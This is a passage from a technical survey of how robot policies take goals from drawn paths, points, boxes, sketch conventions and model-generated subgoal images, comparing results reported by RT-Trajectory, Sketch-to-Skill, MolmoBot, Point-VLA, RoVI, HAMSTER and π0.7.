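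Drawing seems easy for users. According to *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), Iwanaga and colleagues found that people using a sketch interface for a mobile robot reported less workload and found the control more intuitive than people controlling it axis by axis. The study compared two ways of operating a robot, so it doesn't show how good a beginner's paths would be for RT-Trajectory.

### Paths from videos and from code

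The path can be drawn with a mouse or taken from video of a person's hand. Gu and colleagues also filmed people doing the task with one hand, from their own point of view. Software located the thumb and index finger in each frame, used a depth map to find their positions in space, and treated them as the two fingers of a gripper. A person still had to mark the frames where the hand grasped and released the object.

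They also had GPT-4 write code that calculates a path. In an example on Gu and colleagues' project page, the instruction is "open the top drawer". A VLM finds two drawer handles, at heights of 0.63 m and 0.12 m. The code picks the higher one and determines that the gripper can grasp it from the front. It then has the gripper stop 10 cm short of the handle, move in, close and pull back 25 cm. The researchers projected these positions onto the camera image and gave the policy the resulting drawing.

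In both cases they also tried a plain motion planner, which uses no learned policy. It calculates the joint angles that put the gripper at each position on the path, and the arm then moves through them.

| Task | Video: planner | Video: path without height | Video: path with height | Code: planner | Code: path without height | Code: path with height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 42% | 94% | 100% | 83% | 89% | 89% |
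| Open a drawer | 0% | 60% | 90% | 71% | 60% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Average | 22% | 76% | 88% | 60% | 50% | 58% |

The paper prints 39% as the planner's average with video, but its three success rates average 22%.

Paths from video are shaky, and the planner reproduces every error. The learned policy also sees the objects, so it can use the path as a rough guide and correct the grasp. Paths from code are straight and precise, which removes most of this advantage. The planner did better on drawers, with 71% against the policy's 60%, and the two were about equal on average.

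The drawer result probably rests on very few trials, since 71% fits five successes out of seven, and 60% fits three out of five or six out of ten. It is still easy to explain, because GPT-4's code specifies the gripper's angle for the planner to use, while the drawing leaves it out and the policy has to choose its own. But the policy can recover from a failed grasp. In one run it missed the drawer's handle, then pulled the drawer open by its edge.

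The results with code also help show how much the person contributes, because no one drew the path. Picking up objects and opening drawers were both in the training data, so success on them is weak evidence of how well the policies handle new skills. Folding a towel was new, and the policy with height succeeded 25% of the time, while the one without height never did. With people's drawings, both had reached 75%. The sample is tiny, but the results fit the idea that much of the success on new skills came from the people who drew the paths.

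Gu and colleagues also tried an image-generating model, which turned a sentence and a camera image directly into a drawing. They report only examples of success, such as the robot taking an orange can out of a drawer. In later systems, including HAMSTER and MolmoAct, a model also supplies the path.

### What a path leaves open

Even a path that includes height doesn't show which way the gripper should face or how hard it should squeeze. An egg and a tin of beans in the same place would get the same drawing. The policy sets the angle and force based on camera images and its training demonstrations, which works well for cans but less well for unusual objects.

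*L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these gaps and uses drawings in place of demonstrations. On a tablet, users draw a path over a picture of the robot's workspace and mark where the gripper should rotate, open or close. The system positions its camera so that the flat picture loses as little of the movement as possible. If the robot still makes mistakes, the user corrects it by moving the arm by hand. In the user study, people made about 20 drawings in the time it took to give 10 physical demonstrations, partly because software moved the objects around in the picture, so nobody had to rearrange the real ones.

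A depth camera would not remove the ambiguity, because it measures the distance to visible surfaces, and most of a path runs through the empty air in front of them.

A path also doesn't specify its purpose. A line from a jug to a glass could mean "pour some water" or "put the jug next to the glass". If the gripper drops the jug halfway, a policy given the purpose would go back for it, but one that only follows the line would continue to the glass empty. RT-Trajectory doesn't take a language instruction, so its policy can infer the purpose only from the scene and the shape of the path.

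The user draws the path on the first camera image, and it stays the same until the robot has finished. If someone moves the apple in the meantime, the path leads to an empty spot. The policy could not learn what to do then from its training data, because each path came from the same recording as the images and so always matched the scene. The policy did correct imprecise paths, so it might cope with a small shift, but Gu and colleagues did not test a large one.

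Drawing a path around a fragile object doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid it either. Gu and colleagues say that the policy "makes its best effort" to follow the drawing, and that users may want stricter guidance in some places, such as around something breakable. Behaviour cloning has no separate penalty for collisions, so during training a 3 cm deviation into a wine glass can count the same as one over an empty counter.

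The line shows only the centre of the gripper, so even if the gripper follows it exactly, the elbow or a long box in the gripper's fingers could knock over the glass. To rule that out, the robot would need an enforced constraint on its movements, separate from the goal. The policy also needs to keep the gripper in view of the camera, which limits how far the gripper can reach behind or into things.

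### Drawings that start reinforcement learning

A drawing can also help a robot learn one new task by reinforcement learning, which often starts slowly because early successes are rare. In *Sketch-to-Skill*, Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) use drawn paths to get past this slow start.

1. Two cameras, ideally at right angles, photograph the scene, and the user draws the path on both photographs. What looks like depth in one view is sideways movement in the other, so together the two drawings resolve the depth ambiguity.
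2. A network turns the two drawings into 20 control points in space, and a smooth curve through the workspace follows from these points.
3. The robot moves along the curve without reacting to what it sees, and a computer records the images and actions as a demonstration.
4. Behaviour cloning produces a first policy from these recordings.
5. Reinforcement learning improves on it. At each step the system considers one action from the first policy and one from the policy that is still learning, and takes whichever it expects to lead to more reward.

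The system also rewards movements that resemble the drawings:

r̂ = r + λ log D

Here r is the ordinary reward, which is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. D is a network's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a movement came from one of the drawing-based demonstrations, and λ sets how much this estimate counts. With λ = 0.1, a movement with D = 0.9 reduces the reward by 0.01, and one with D = 0.1 reduces it by 0.23. Yu and colleagues found little difference between values of λ from 0.005 to 0.1, but much worse results at 0.5. At 0.5, a single movement with D = 0.1 reduces the reward by 1.15, which is more than the reward for completing the task. This may be why the results were worse.

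Yu and colleagues report that, in simulation, the method reached about 96% of the performance of a similar method that started from high-quality demonstrations, and about 2.7 times that of reinforcement learning alone. The result held even on tasks that require the gripper to close. The drawings contain no information about the gripper, so the robot had to discover by trial and error when to close it.

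They also tested three tasks on a real arm. The second column of the table shows the policy after behaviour cloning alone, and the third after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Behaviour cloning from drawings | After reinforcement learning | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 80% | 80% | 30,000 |
| Press a toaster's lever | 60% | about 90% | 10,000 |
| Move toast to a plate | 36% | about 80% | 30,000 |

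The benefit of practice is clearest on the toast task. When the robot follows drawn paths that contain no information about the gripper, it reaches its goal about a third of the time, and practice more than doubles that rate. Practice didn't help on the button task, where following a correct path is nearly all the robot has to do.

The method still needs a lot of human work. Yu and colleagues recorded about 85 remote-controlled movements to train the real robot's network for interpreting drawings. A person also put the objects back after each attempt and told the system whether it had succeeded. If each interaction is one control step, 30,000 interactions take a little over an hour at the robot's 7.5 steps a second, not counting the resets.

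One of their experiments supports using colour to show time. In a simulated assembly task, the gripper's path crosses itself, and a line of one colour doesn't show which branch comes first. When the line changed from green to red along its length, the error in the predicted path fell from 0.238 to 0.153.

In RT-Trajectory, a user can give the trained policy a new drawing for each new task. Sketch-to-Skill uses drawings to train a policy for one task. That policy takes no drawing as input, so a new task requires new drawings and more practice. However, the policy can learn to do its task better than the original drawings would.

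### Choosing among a policy's own actions

A path can also guide a policy that was never trained to take one as input. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a VLM draws a path once at the start of the task. A version of the VLA π0 then proposes five short action sequences at a time, and the system selects one by comparing them with the path. The comparison takes less than a millisecond, so the robot can still act 15 times a second.

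This needs no retraining, but it can only select from what the policy already does. If each proposal had an independent 20% chance of going round an obstacle the right way, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five proposals did so. If the policy never goes that way, five proposals are no better than one. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) makes the same criticism of a related group of methods, including one that uses people's sketches and clicks to influence which actions a policy samples.

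### Arrows that take an arm round an obstacle

Some movements look right in the image but are impossible. Suppose a robot has to lift a box out of a rack with two arms, and its right arm is between the rack's posts. The handle is close, and in most demonstrations the gripper went straight to it. But from this position a post blocks the direct path, so the arm must first go back around the post. The image looks almost the same as one in which the direct path is clear.

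Wu, Kumar and Berenson (2026) address such cases in *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies*. They use the linking number, which counts how many times one closed loop passes through another. Two separate rings have a linking number of 0, and two neighbouring links of a chain have 1 (or −1, depending on direction). Here, one loop runs along the robot's arms and the box, with imaginary straight lines from the grippers to the handles, and the other follows the rack. If the linking number is 1, the right arm is on the wrong side of the post, and the robot has to bring the number to 0 before it reaches for the handle.

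A simulator can calculate the linking number, but a real robot would need to know the exact position of everything to do the same. The researchers therefore used the simulator to make training data. They ran a VLA, pushed the gripper to random positions nearby, and had a planner find a way back whenever the linking number was wrong. A VLM learned from these examples to estimate the number from a camera image and to predict a route as a series of pixels. A program draws the route on the image as an arrow, and the VLA receives this image with the usual sentence.

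Unlike the drawing in RT-Trajectory, the arrow changes as the robot works. The system takes a new image and redraws the arrow after every ten actions. In some trials the VLM first sent the gripper straight towards the handle, then corrected its estimate and redirected the arm round the post. The robot also still receives the sentence, so the arrow doesn't have to convey the purpose of the task.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with the same VLA trained only on the original demonstrations, and with PEEK, an earlier method that draws a path and masks the parts of the image it classifies as irrelevant. The table shows success rates in simulation, with π0 first and π0.5 second. The rope task has no obstacle and was used to check that the arrows don't reduce performance.

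| Task | Trials | Original demonstrations | PEEK | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a rope to a goal | 50 | 70%, 52% | 54%, 50% | 66%, 64% |
| Thread a cable through a loop | 100 | 49%, 47% | 13%, 20% | 71%, 77% |
| Lift a box out of a rack | 100 | 31%, 45% | 57%, 66% | 84%, 82% |

In 30 real-robot trials of the box task with π0, the robot succeeded 60% of the time with the arrows, 20% with the original VLA and 3% with PEEK. The arm reached the correct side of the post in 83% of attempts with the arrows, 30% with the original VLA and 20% with PEEK, so at least some of the failures with the arrows happened after the arm had taken the right route.

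PEEK's masks often hid the posts that the arm had to avoid. The posts don't affect which object the robot should lift, but they determine how it can reach that object. The real-robot comparison puts PEEK at a greater disadvantage than the simulated one, because the researchers adapted their own VLM to the real scene with 1,000 hand-labelled images and did not adapt PEEK's.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the arrows. The VLA that follows them also trained on the extra demonstrations of moving round obstacles, which the original VLA never saw. Those demonstrations might have helped even without arrows. Wu and colleagues do not report results for a VLA trained on the extra demonstrations without arrows, which would be the most direct test.

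## Points and marks on the camera image

A drawn path fixes the route as well as the destination. Often the user only needs to show which egg to take or where on the table to put the cup, and a point target or a simple mark on the camera image is enough. The route can be left to the policy.

### Text, drawing or mask

A policy can receive a location as text, for example "x = 0.75, y = 0.5". These normalised coordinates run from 0 at the left or top edge of the image to 1 at the right or bottom edge. A program can also draw a dot or a box on the image. It can instead supply the target's location as a separate mask, as Shahriar and colleagues did.

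When coordinates are given as text, the policy has to learn which place in the image each number refers to. A box drawn on the image marks the place directly, but it hides a few pixels. A mask leaves the image unchanged, but it needs an extra input that most ready-made VLAs don't have.

### How MolmoBot takes a point

MolmoBot is a VLA from the research institute Ai2, built on a VLM with four billion parameters. According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), it learned entirely in simulation, from 1.7 million demonstrations that motion planners produced. It can take points in addition to an instruction:

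1. The system stores the first camera image of the task, which the paper calls the grounding frame.
2. It divides the point's pixel position by the width and height of that image. The robot's head camera produces images of 768 by 576 pixels, so a point on a door at column 576 and row 288 becomes (0.75, 0.5).
3. It adds a short tag to the instruction, containing these coordinates and the name of the object. "Open the door" is then followed by 0.75, 0.5 and "door".
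4. The VLM processes the grounding frame, the current camera images and the extended instruction. A second network uses the result to compute the next 16 actions. The robot carries out eight of them before the model computes new ones.

The points need no human labelling, because the simulator records which pixels belong to which object. For MolmoBot-SPOC, a smaller policy from the same project, the training point is one of ten candidates on the target object. This should help the policy work even when a user clicks imprecisely. It probably also trains the policy to use the point mainly to identify the object, rather than to decide where to grasp it.

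In its best-known result, MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5. Both policies received only sentences. Three policies for a wheeled two-armed robot also took points. In simulation, they opened doors in 59 to 78% of attempts, and drawers and cabinets in 22 to 25%. None of the main comparisons tests the same policy with and without points, so these figures don't show how much the points helped.

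### What a mark adds to a sentence

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Choose What to Manipulate*, training three versions of one policy design with a sentence, a point at the centre of the target, or a box around it. The robot had to throw away rubbish, fetch a drink, press a button or pour water, always with similar-looking objects nearby. Averaged over the four tasks and two kinds of distractor, the policy scored about 49% with sentences, 72% with points and 91% with boxes. These scores combine the stages completed with the time taken, so they are not success rates.

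The test was easier for the sentence policy, which only had to handle objects from its training data. That policy had no large-scale pretraining on text and images, but this can't explain the whole gap, because OpenVLA-OFT had such pretraining and scored between 37 and 60% after training on the same tasks.

Wu and colleagues suggest that boxes did better than points because a box also shows the size of the object, which helps the policy open the gripper by the right amount.

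The training data came from a handheld gripper with a small laser on it. A person points the laser at the target, says its name and does the task. One network finds the laser dot in the first frame, and another, SAM 2, outlines the object under the dot and follows it through the video.

In *Point What You Mean*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained π0.5 to follow a box drawn on the first camera image. They called the policy Point-VLA, although they tested it with boxes. It receives the marked image with the current camera images and a minimal instruction such as "pick up". They compared it with one version that received a full description and another that received a sentence containing a picture of the target.

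| Task | Full description | Sentence with picture | Short command with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an irregular object, such as a lump of clay | 30.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Pick an object not seen in training | 57.5% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Pick one of eight identical bottles | 43.3% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Pick an egg from a chosen slot | 10.0% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| Place a cup on a bare tabletop | 30.0% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
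| Place an egg in a chosen slot | 23.3% | 20.0% | 90.0% |

The picture helped when the policy had not learned an object's name or the object was hard to describe. It did not help with the eight bottles, because a picture of one matches them all. The box showed where the target was, so the policy did not need the target's name or a distinctive appearance to find it.

The researchers chose these tasks because they are hard to describe, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary requests. They also gave the descriptions to VLMs, which located the right bottle about 70% of the time and the right slot about 60%. The descriptions were therefore hard but usable, and the policy that picked the correct egg 10% of the time failed to use much of the information in them.

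### What a point leaves open

A point on a teapot's handle could mean the handle or the whole teapot. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) tests pointing at whole objects and pointing at their parts as separate skills. In *Action-Sketcher*, the model itself marks a point on the handle to show where to lift the teapot, and points on the spout and the cup to show what to line up for pouring. If a policy's training points fell anywhere on the object, its training would not teach it to treat a point on the handle differently from one on the lid.

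A point inside a bowl is similarly ambiguous. The user may want the robot to pick up the bowl, put something into it or wipe its surface. A short instruction usually resolves this, so Point-VLA still takes one. But if the user says "put it here" and marks a point on a closed box, the robot can't tell whether to put the object on top or inside.

A point, like a path drawn in 2D, does not specify depth. A depth camera provides the depth when the user points at a visible surface such as a mug, but not when the target is 20 cm above the mug.

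### How pixels become centimetres

Many systems get the point from a VLM rather than from the user, so the VLM's accuracy matters. *PointArena* (2025) tests that accuracy with a set of images, with people's preferences between models' answers, and with a robot arm that acts on the points. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Molmo-72B came close to human accuracy in some categories, while LLaVA, Grok and Claude did consistently worse. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the ranking is out of date.

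*MolmoPoint* (2026) compares two models trained on the same data, one of which points by selecting pieces of the image. That model is better at finding small objects and can be more precise than its predecessor. But it sometimes miscounts by one when it has to point at many similar objects, so a robot using it to empty a tray of eggs could leave one behind.

How a test or training method scores points also matters. *PointRL* (2026) trains a VLM to point by checking its answers against existing boxes and object outlines. If any point inside an outline counts as correct, a model can score very well without learning which part of a mug a gripper should hold. The benchmark *Point-It-Out* (2025) tells the Molmo model that the object always exists and not to answer that there is none, so its results can't show whether the model would point at the wrong bottle when the right one is missing.

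To convert an error in pixels to centimetres, suppose that the camera's image is H pixels high and covers an angle θ from top to bottom. On a surface that faces the camera at distance Z, an error of n pixels corresponds to

e = n · 2Z · tan(θ/2) / H

If an image is 352 pixels high, as in MolmoBot's tabletop data, and the camera's vertical field of view is 68°, one pixel covers 2 × 80 × 0.675 / 352 = 0.31 cm at a distance of 80 cm. An error of 10 pixels is then 3.1 cm. A hen's egg is about 4.5 cm wide, so a point 10 pixels from its centre misses it. If the eggs are 5 cm apart, centre to centre, and the error is towards the next egg, the point is closer to that egg's centre than to the intended one's.

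Rounding adds a little error to coordinates written as text. These images are 624 pixels wide, so rounding to two decimal places can shift the point sideways by about 3 pixels, or 1 cm.

On a tabletop the error is often larger because the camera views the surface at an angle. If the camera points 30° below the horizontal, 10 pixels up or down the image correspond to about 6 cm along the table.

At the edge of an object, a small error in the marked point can cause a large error in the target position. Suppose the camera is 60 cm above the table and a mug 10 cm tall stands 60 cm away, measured along the table. The line from the camera to the rim drops 50 cm over those 60 cm. If the point is one pixel too high, the line passes over the rim, drops the remaining 10 cm and hits the table 12 cm further back. A system that looks up the depth at that pixel would send the gripper to an empty spot behind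 the mug. A policy that also receives an image of the mug may correct the error, but it may send the gripper to a different object if several are close together.

### When the point no longer fits the scene

Text coordinates refer to a place in one image. If the camera in the example turns by 5°, everything near the centre of the image moves by about 23 pixels, or 7 cm at a distance of 80 cm. If someone moves the tray, the coordinates become outdated even if the camera stays still.

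Yu and colleagues tested this by moving the egg tray up to 10 cm after marking the target. They compared the drawn box with the same box's coordinates written as text, and with an image that was blank outside the box. The blanked image removes the surrounding scene, while a separate mask leaves the camera image intact.

| Goal input | Pick an egg, tray still | Pick an egg, tray moved | Pick from clutter | Place on bare table |
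|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 10% | 13% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Coordinates as text | 70% | 37% | 83% | 73% |
| Only the target visible | 43% | 10% | 73% | 77% |
| Box drawn on the image | 86.7% | 80% | 94.3% | 95.0% |

The marked image shows which slot in the tray holds the chosen egg, for example the one in the second row and third column. The policy can then find the same slot in the current image, even if the tray has moved. An image of the egg alone doesn't show its slot, and coordinates would still give the egg's old position.

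The researchers conclude that the drawn format itself accounts for the higher success rate, because the text contains the same coordinates. But their training also matters. They shifted the marked image at random, together with its box, so that the policy could not rely on absolute positions. Without this step, success with the moved tray fell from 80% to 20%, below the 37% for text coordinates. The policy therefore also has to learn to use the surroundings of the box. MolmoBot's grounding frame similarly lets its policy compare the two images, but *MolmoB0T*'s main results include no test with a moved target.

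A tracker can keep the mark up to date. In Wu and colleagues' system, an object detector draws a new box on every camera image. The policy also keeps the first marked image throughout the task, in case the detector loses the target. When the researchers deleted 60% of the later boxes at random, the score fell from 90.5% to 80.8%. Without the stored first image, the same deletion lowered it from 89.4% to 25.7%. The stored image also helped when the boxes were slightly misplaced.

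Real detectors tend to fail for longer stretches, for instance while the gripper hides the object. When 60% of boxes are deleted at random, the chance of losing ten in a row is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the object moves while the detector has lost it, the stored image shows the old position. The test therefore probably overstates how robust the system would be in a busy kitchen.

### A small drawn language

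A point or box needs words to say what the robot should do. Li, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Visual Instruction*, tried to replace the words with more marks. They suggest this for places such as libraries and hospitals, where talking to a robot would be a nuisance. The user draws on the first camera image with a stylus, following these conventions:

- A circle marks a place to interact with, such as an object to pick up or a button to press.
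- An arrow moves an object. Its tail shows where to grasp, its shaft the route and its head the destination.
- A circle with an arrow rotates an object around the circle's centre.
- Green marks belong to the first step, blue to the second and pink to the third. Numbers tell two robot arms apart.

The system, RoVI, gives the drawing to a VLM instead of a policy trained on demonstrations. The VLM interprets the drawing, describes the task in words and writes Python code with commands such as "move" and "grasp". A separate detector, trained on 2,000 images, finds the ends and bends of the arrows and the centres of the circles. RoVI uses a depth camera to convert these pixels into 3D positions. Another program proposes grasps, and RoVI takes the one closest to the marked point, which can correct a small error in the point's position.

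Li and colleagues tested RoVI on eight real tasks, with ten trials each. It succeeded 82.5% of the time with GPT-4o as the VLM and 87.5% with LLaVA-13B, a smaller model they trained on 15,000 examples of drawings and answers. Two systems that took instructions as sentences, CoPa and VoxPoser, succeeded 45% and 35% of the time. (The paper gives 43.8% for VoxPoser, but VoxPoser's eight task results average 35%.) On a task that required a particular route, CoPa and VoxPoser failed every time, while RoVI succeeded in 60 to 70% of trials.

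As with RT-Trajectory, some of this advantage comes from the user's input, because the arrow gave RoVI the grasp point, the route and the destination.

LLaVA-13B's written descriptions and plans were right only 38% of the time on the real tasks, yet the robot succeeded far more often. The code takes its positions from the marks, so the gripper will still go to a lemon even if the model calls it a potato. A user who checked only the description might therefore stop a robot that was about to do the right thing.

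### When people and robots read marks differently

RoVI's VLM can also misinterpret the drawing itself. Li and colleagues compared loose hand-drawn marks with tidy ones, in which a standard triangle replaced the drawn arrowhead. With the tidy marks, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 57% to 97%, and its accuracy on rotations rose from 20% to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 70% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97% to 90%. Li and colleagues conclude that tidy marks are easier for VLMs to understand, but the overall gain came entirely from GPT-4o. These models date from 2024, and current ones may handle both styles better.

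People also have to learn the conventions, which is the larger difficulty. A user might draw a green circle on a can and a blue circle on a shelf. In RT-Trajectory, green marks where the gripper closes and blue where it opens, so the circles mean "take the can and leave it on the shelf". In RoVI, the same circles mean "do something with the can, then do something at the shelf", with no instruction to carry the can there.

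*PIVOT* (2024) uses colour to show depth. A program draws possible movements as arrows, and a VLM chooses among them. Red arrows show movement away from the camera, and blue arrows show movement towards it. A user familiar with this scheme could misread a blue arrow in RoVI, where it marks the second step.

Even within RoVI, a circle on a tap could mean that the robot should hold it, press it or use it as a pivot. The VLM has to infer which the user meant from the object and the other marks. Like an ambiguous sentence, an unfamiliar drawing may be clear to the person who made it but lead the robot to do a different task.

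## Goals drawn or written by another model

Instead of drawing a goal, a user can give a sentence to a high-level model, which turns it into a path, a set of marks or a picture. A low-level policy then takes this intermediate goal as its input. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4 compute paths for RT-Trajectory, and later researchers trained models specifically to do this.

The user then doesn't have to draw anything, and the policy still gets the positions that a sentence lacks. The split also suits the two models' abilities. A large VLM may be able to identify which object on a table is salty, but it has never controlled this particular arm. A small policy trained on a few hundred demonstrations can grasp accurately but has learned very few words.

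*HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLM to draw paths for a separate policy. *MolmoAct* (2025) and *Action-Sketcher* each describe a single model that draws a plan before it acts. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a VLA from Physical Intelligence receives generated pictures of what the scene should look like next.

| System | Input | Intermediate goal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
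| HAMSTER | Sentence and one camera image | Path, with the places where the gripper closes and opens | Movements from a separate policy |
| MolmoAct | Sentence and camera view | Estimate of depth, then a path that the user can edit | Movements from the same model |
| Action-Sketcher | Sentence, camera views and list of finished subtasks | Next subtask in words, with points, boxes and arrows | Movements from the same model |
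| π0.7 | Sentence, camera views, desired speed and quality | Next subtask in words, with subgoal images | Movements from a separate policy |

### HAMSTER's predicted paths

HAMSTER turns a sentence into movement in four steps.

1. A VLM with 13 billion parameters receives the sentence and one camera image.
2. It writes a path as text, in the form of a few image coordinates between 0 and 1, with tags where the gripper should close or open.
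3. A program draws the path on the policy's camera images, with colours and circles much like those in RT-Trajectory.
4. The policy, which also uses a depth camera, moves the arm.

The VLM runs only once or a few times per task, so it can be large and slow. OpenVLA must run its whole seven-billion-parameter network for every action, which limits it to about six actions a second on a powerful graphics card.

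The VLM can learn to draw paths from data that show where the gripper was in the image but don't record the commands that moved the joints. Li and colleagues could therefore train it on about 320,000 simulated examples, recordings from other laboratories and 770,000 examples of pointing at objects and places. None of these data came from the place where they tested the robot, but the low-level policies learned from only 320 demonstrations recorded there.

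A recorded path can have more than a hundred steps, so the researchers simplify it before training. An algorithm draws a straight line between the path's two ends and finds the point on the path furthest from the line. If that distance is more than 5% of the image size, the algorithm keeps the point and repeats the procedure on each side of it. A short task ends up with two to five points. Such paths are easier to predict, but small detours disappear from the training data. In an image 360 pixels wide, a curve that swings 15 pixels around the stem of a wine glass becomes a straight line through the stem.

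The researchers tested two low-level policies, RVT-2 and 3D-DA, with and without paths, on 74 tasks. They varied the objects, the lighting and the wording. They compared these policies with OpenVLA, fine-tuned on the same 320 demonstrations. The scores in the table include partial credit. In pick-and-place tasks, for example, the robot earns a quarter of a point each for reaching the object, lifting it, moving it to the container and putting it in.

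| Task | RVT-2 alone | 3D-DA alone | OpenVLA | RVT-2 with path | 3D-DA with path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Press a button | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Knock an object down | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The paper claims in one place that HAMSTER more than doubled OpenVLA's performance, and in another that HAMSTER improved on OpenVLA by 50%. The 50% figure fits the table better.

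Much of the benefit seems to come from the VLM's knowledge. When the instruction was to pick up "the object with color of lavender" and put it in the black bowl, OpenVLA and both policies without paths scored 0, while both policies with paths scored 1. A policy that follows a path doesn't have to match the word "lavender" to an object itself.

More training data alone would probably not have produced the same gain. The researchers trained a version of OpenVLA on the simulated tasks that had helped their VLM, and it scored 0.54 on six simple pick-and-place tasks, compared with 0.58 without the extra training. The test was small, but it supports their view that simulated data transfer more easily to drawn paths than to joint movements.

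### Models that draw their own plan

MolmoAct predicts both the path and the actions with one model. It first generates tokens that represent depth, then a path, and then the actions. The depth tokens give it information that a flat path lacks. The user can edit the path before the robot follows it. *MolmoAct* reports that the model outperformed strong VLAs in simulation and on real robots, and that light fine-tuning was enough to adapt it to new tasks and robots. A successor, *MolmoAct2*, followed in May 2026.

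Action-Sketcher also plans and acts with one model, but it makes a new drawing for each subtask. To plan, the model picks the next subtask based on the instruction and the list of finished subtasks, then describes the marks for it. It then mostly outputs movements, and returns to planning when a subtask ends, something goes wrong or a person intervenes.

A drawing for one subtask can be more detailed than one path for a whole task. HAMSTER's paths can't express rotation, but Action-Sketcher has a separate arrow for it, with a centre, an axis and a direction. To pour tea, the model marks points on the teapot and the cup, then adds an arrow from the spout to the cup and a rotation arrow to tilt the pot. It can add more arrows to level the pot again and move it away so that it doesn't drip on the table.

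To teach the model to plan this way, the researchers made 21,000 examples from 2,600 of their own recordings and 1,700 existing ones. *Action-Sketcher* reports more success on long tasks and better recovery when the scene changes, both in simulation and on real robots.

### π0.7 and pictures of the near future

In π0.7, the intermediate goal is a set of images generated by a world model, a model that predicts how a scene will change. This world model is an image generator with 14 billion parameters, adapted to robot scenes.

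1. A high-level policy, or a person, breaks the task into subtasks. For "clean the kitchen", the next subtask might be "open the fridge door".
2. The world model receives this subtask and the current camera images. It generates up to three subgoal images, one for the front camera and one for the camera on each wrist, which show the scene at the end of the subtask.
3. The low-level policy, with about five billion parameters, receives the subgoal images along with the task, the subtask, the current camera images and labels for the desired speed and quality. It then computes the next 50 actions, of which the robot carries out 15 or 25.
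4. The world model generates new images when the subtask changes, or after four seconds.

The images can show details that the words leave out. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle, but a picture from the wrist camera can show the gripper around it.

Ai and colleagues got most of the training images by hindsight relabelling, using real frames from the end of a subtask or up to four seconds ahead. They also included many generated images so that the policy would learn to work with those too. Only a quarter of the training examples included subgoal images. Given an image of the near future, the policy only has to predict the movement that connects two pictures, and it learned this much faster than it learned to act without such an image.

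The researchers compared the policy with and without subgoal images on several kinds of task.

| Test | Effect of subgoal images |
|---|---|
| Unusual descriptions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" | More successes |
| Move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the training task | Critical for success |
| Fold shirts and towels on a robot with no folding data | Clear improvement |
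| Use an air fryer or toaster with step-by-step instructions from a person | Further improvement |
| New short tasks, such as wiping headphones | Little difference |

The paper shows most of these results as bar charts without exact values, but it reports that the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts at shirt folding with subgoal images. Ten experienced operators controlling the same robot remotely succeeded in 80.6%. They had folded shirts with another robot but never with this one, and got no practice beforehand.

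The microwave task is the most informative. In the training data, food went from the fridge to the microwave and never the other way, so a policy could learn to ignore the written instruction in that scene. A goal image of the food back in the fridge is harder to confuse with the usual task. Ai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the world model's training on large amounts of web data, which helps it turn unfamiliar instructions into suitable images.

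The comparison doesn't show how much the image format contributed, because the version with subgoal images also used what a second, much larger model had learned. A fairer test would have a similarly large model describe the subgoal in detailed words. But the results for short tasks suggest that subgoal images add little when the policy can already interpret the sentence.

Sometimes the policy mainly lacks the right sequence of steps. In Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.7* (2026), a robot given only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer" did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person told it each step. The researchers then trained the high-level policy on these spoken steps, and the robot could do the task without the person.

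### Ambiguity in the training data

The speed and quality labels address a different ambiguity. π0.7 learned from careful demonstrations, clumsy ones, failed attempts and recordings of earlier policies, so the same scene and sentence could lead to different movements. Ai and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data without further labels would average the different strategies and perform worse.

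Suppose 70% of the recordings show somebody smoothing a sleeve before folding it, and in the other 30% the person skips this step. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled recordings will skip the smoothing about 30% of the time. If the recordings without smoothing all have low quality ratings, a policy trained with the ratings can learn to smooth the sleeve whenever the user asks for high quality.

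Each training recording has a label for its length, a quality rating from 1 to 5, and labels for the parts where the robot made a mistake. In use, the system always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. It also specifies a speed that only about the fastest 15% of recordings reached.

The researchers tested the labels on recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by remote control. They trained policies on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. With the labels, performance kept improving as they added data, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without the labels, adding the worse recordings could reduce performance.

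Subgoal images reduce the ambiguity further, because they can show things that are hard to put into words, such as exactly how a well-folded shirt should look. Labels and images can help the policy distinguish between different ways of doing a task in its training data, but they don't show which task the user has in mind if the request is ambiguous.

### How an error reaches the gripper

In the tabletop example, the user wants the apple beside the left orange but says only "put the apple next to the orange". A system like HAMSTER could then go wrong as follows.

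1. The VLM finds two oranges and chooses the one on the right.
2. It writes a path that picks up the apple and ends beside that orange. The path doesn't show that the other orange was equally plausible.
3. A program draws the path on the camera image as a clear line with a circle at the end.
4. The policy follows the line accurately and puts the apple beside the wrong orange.

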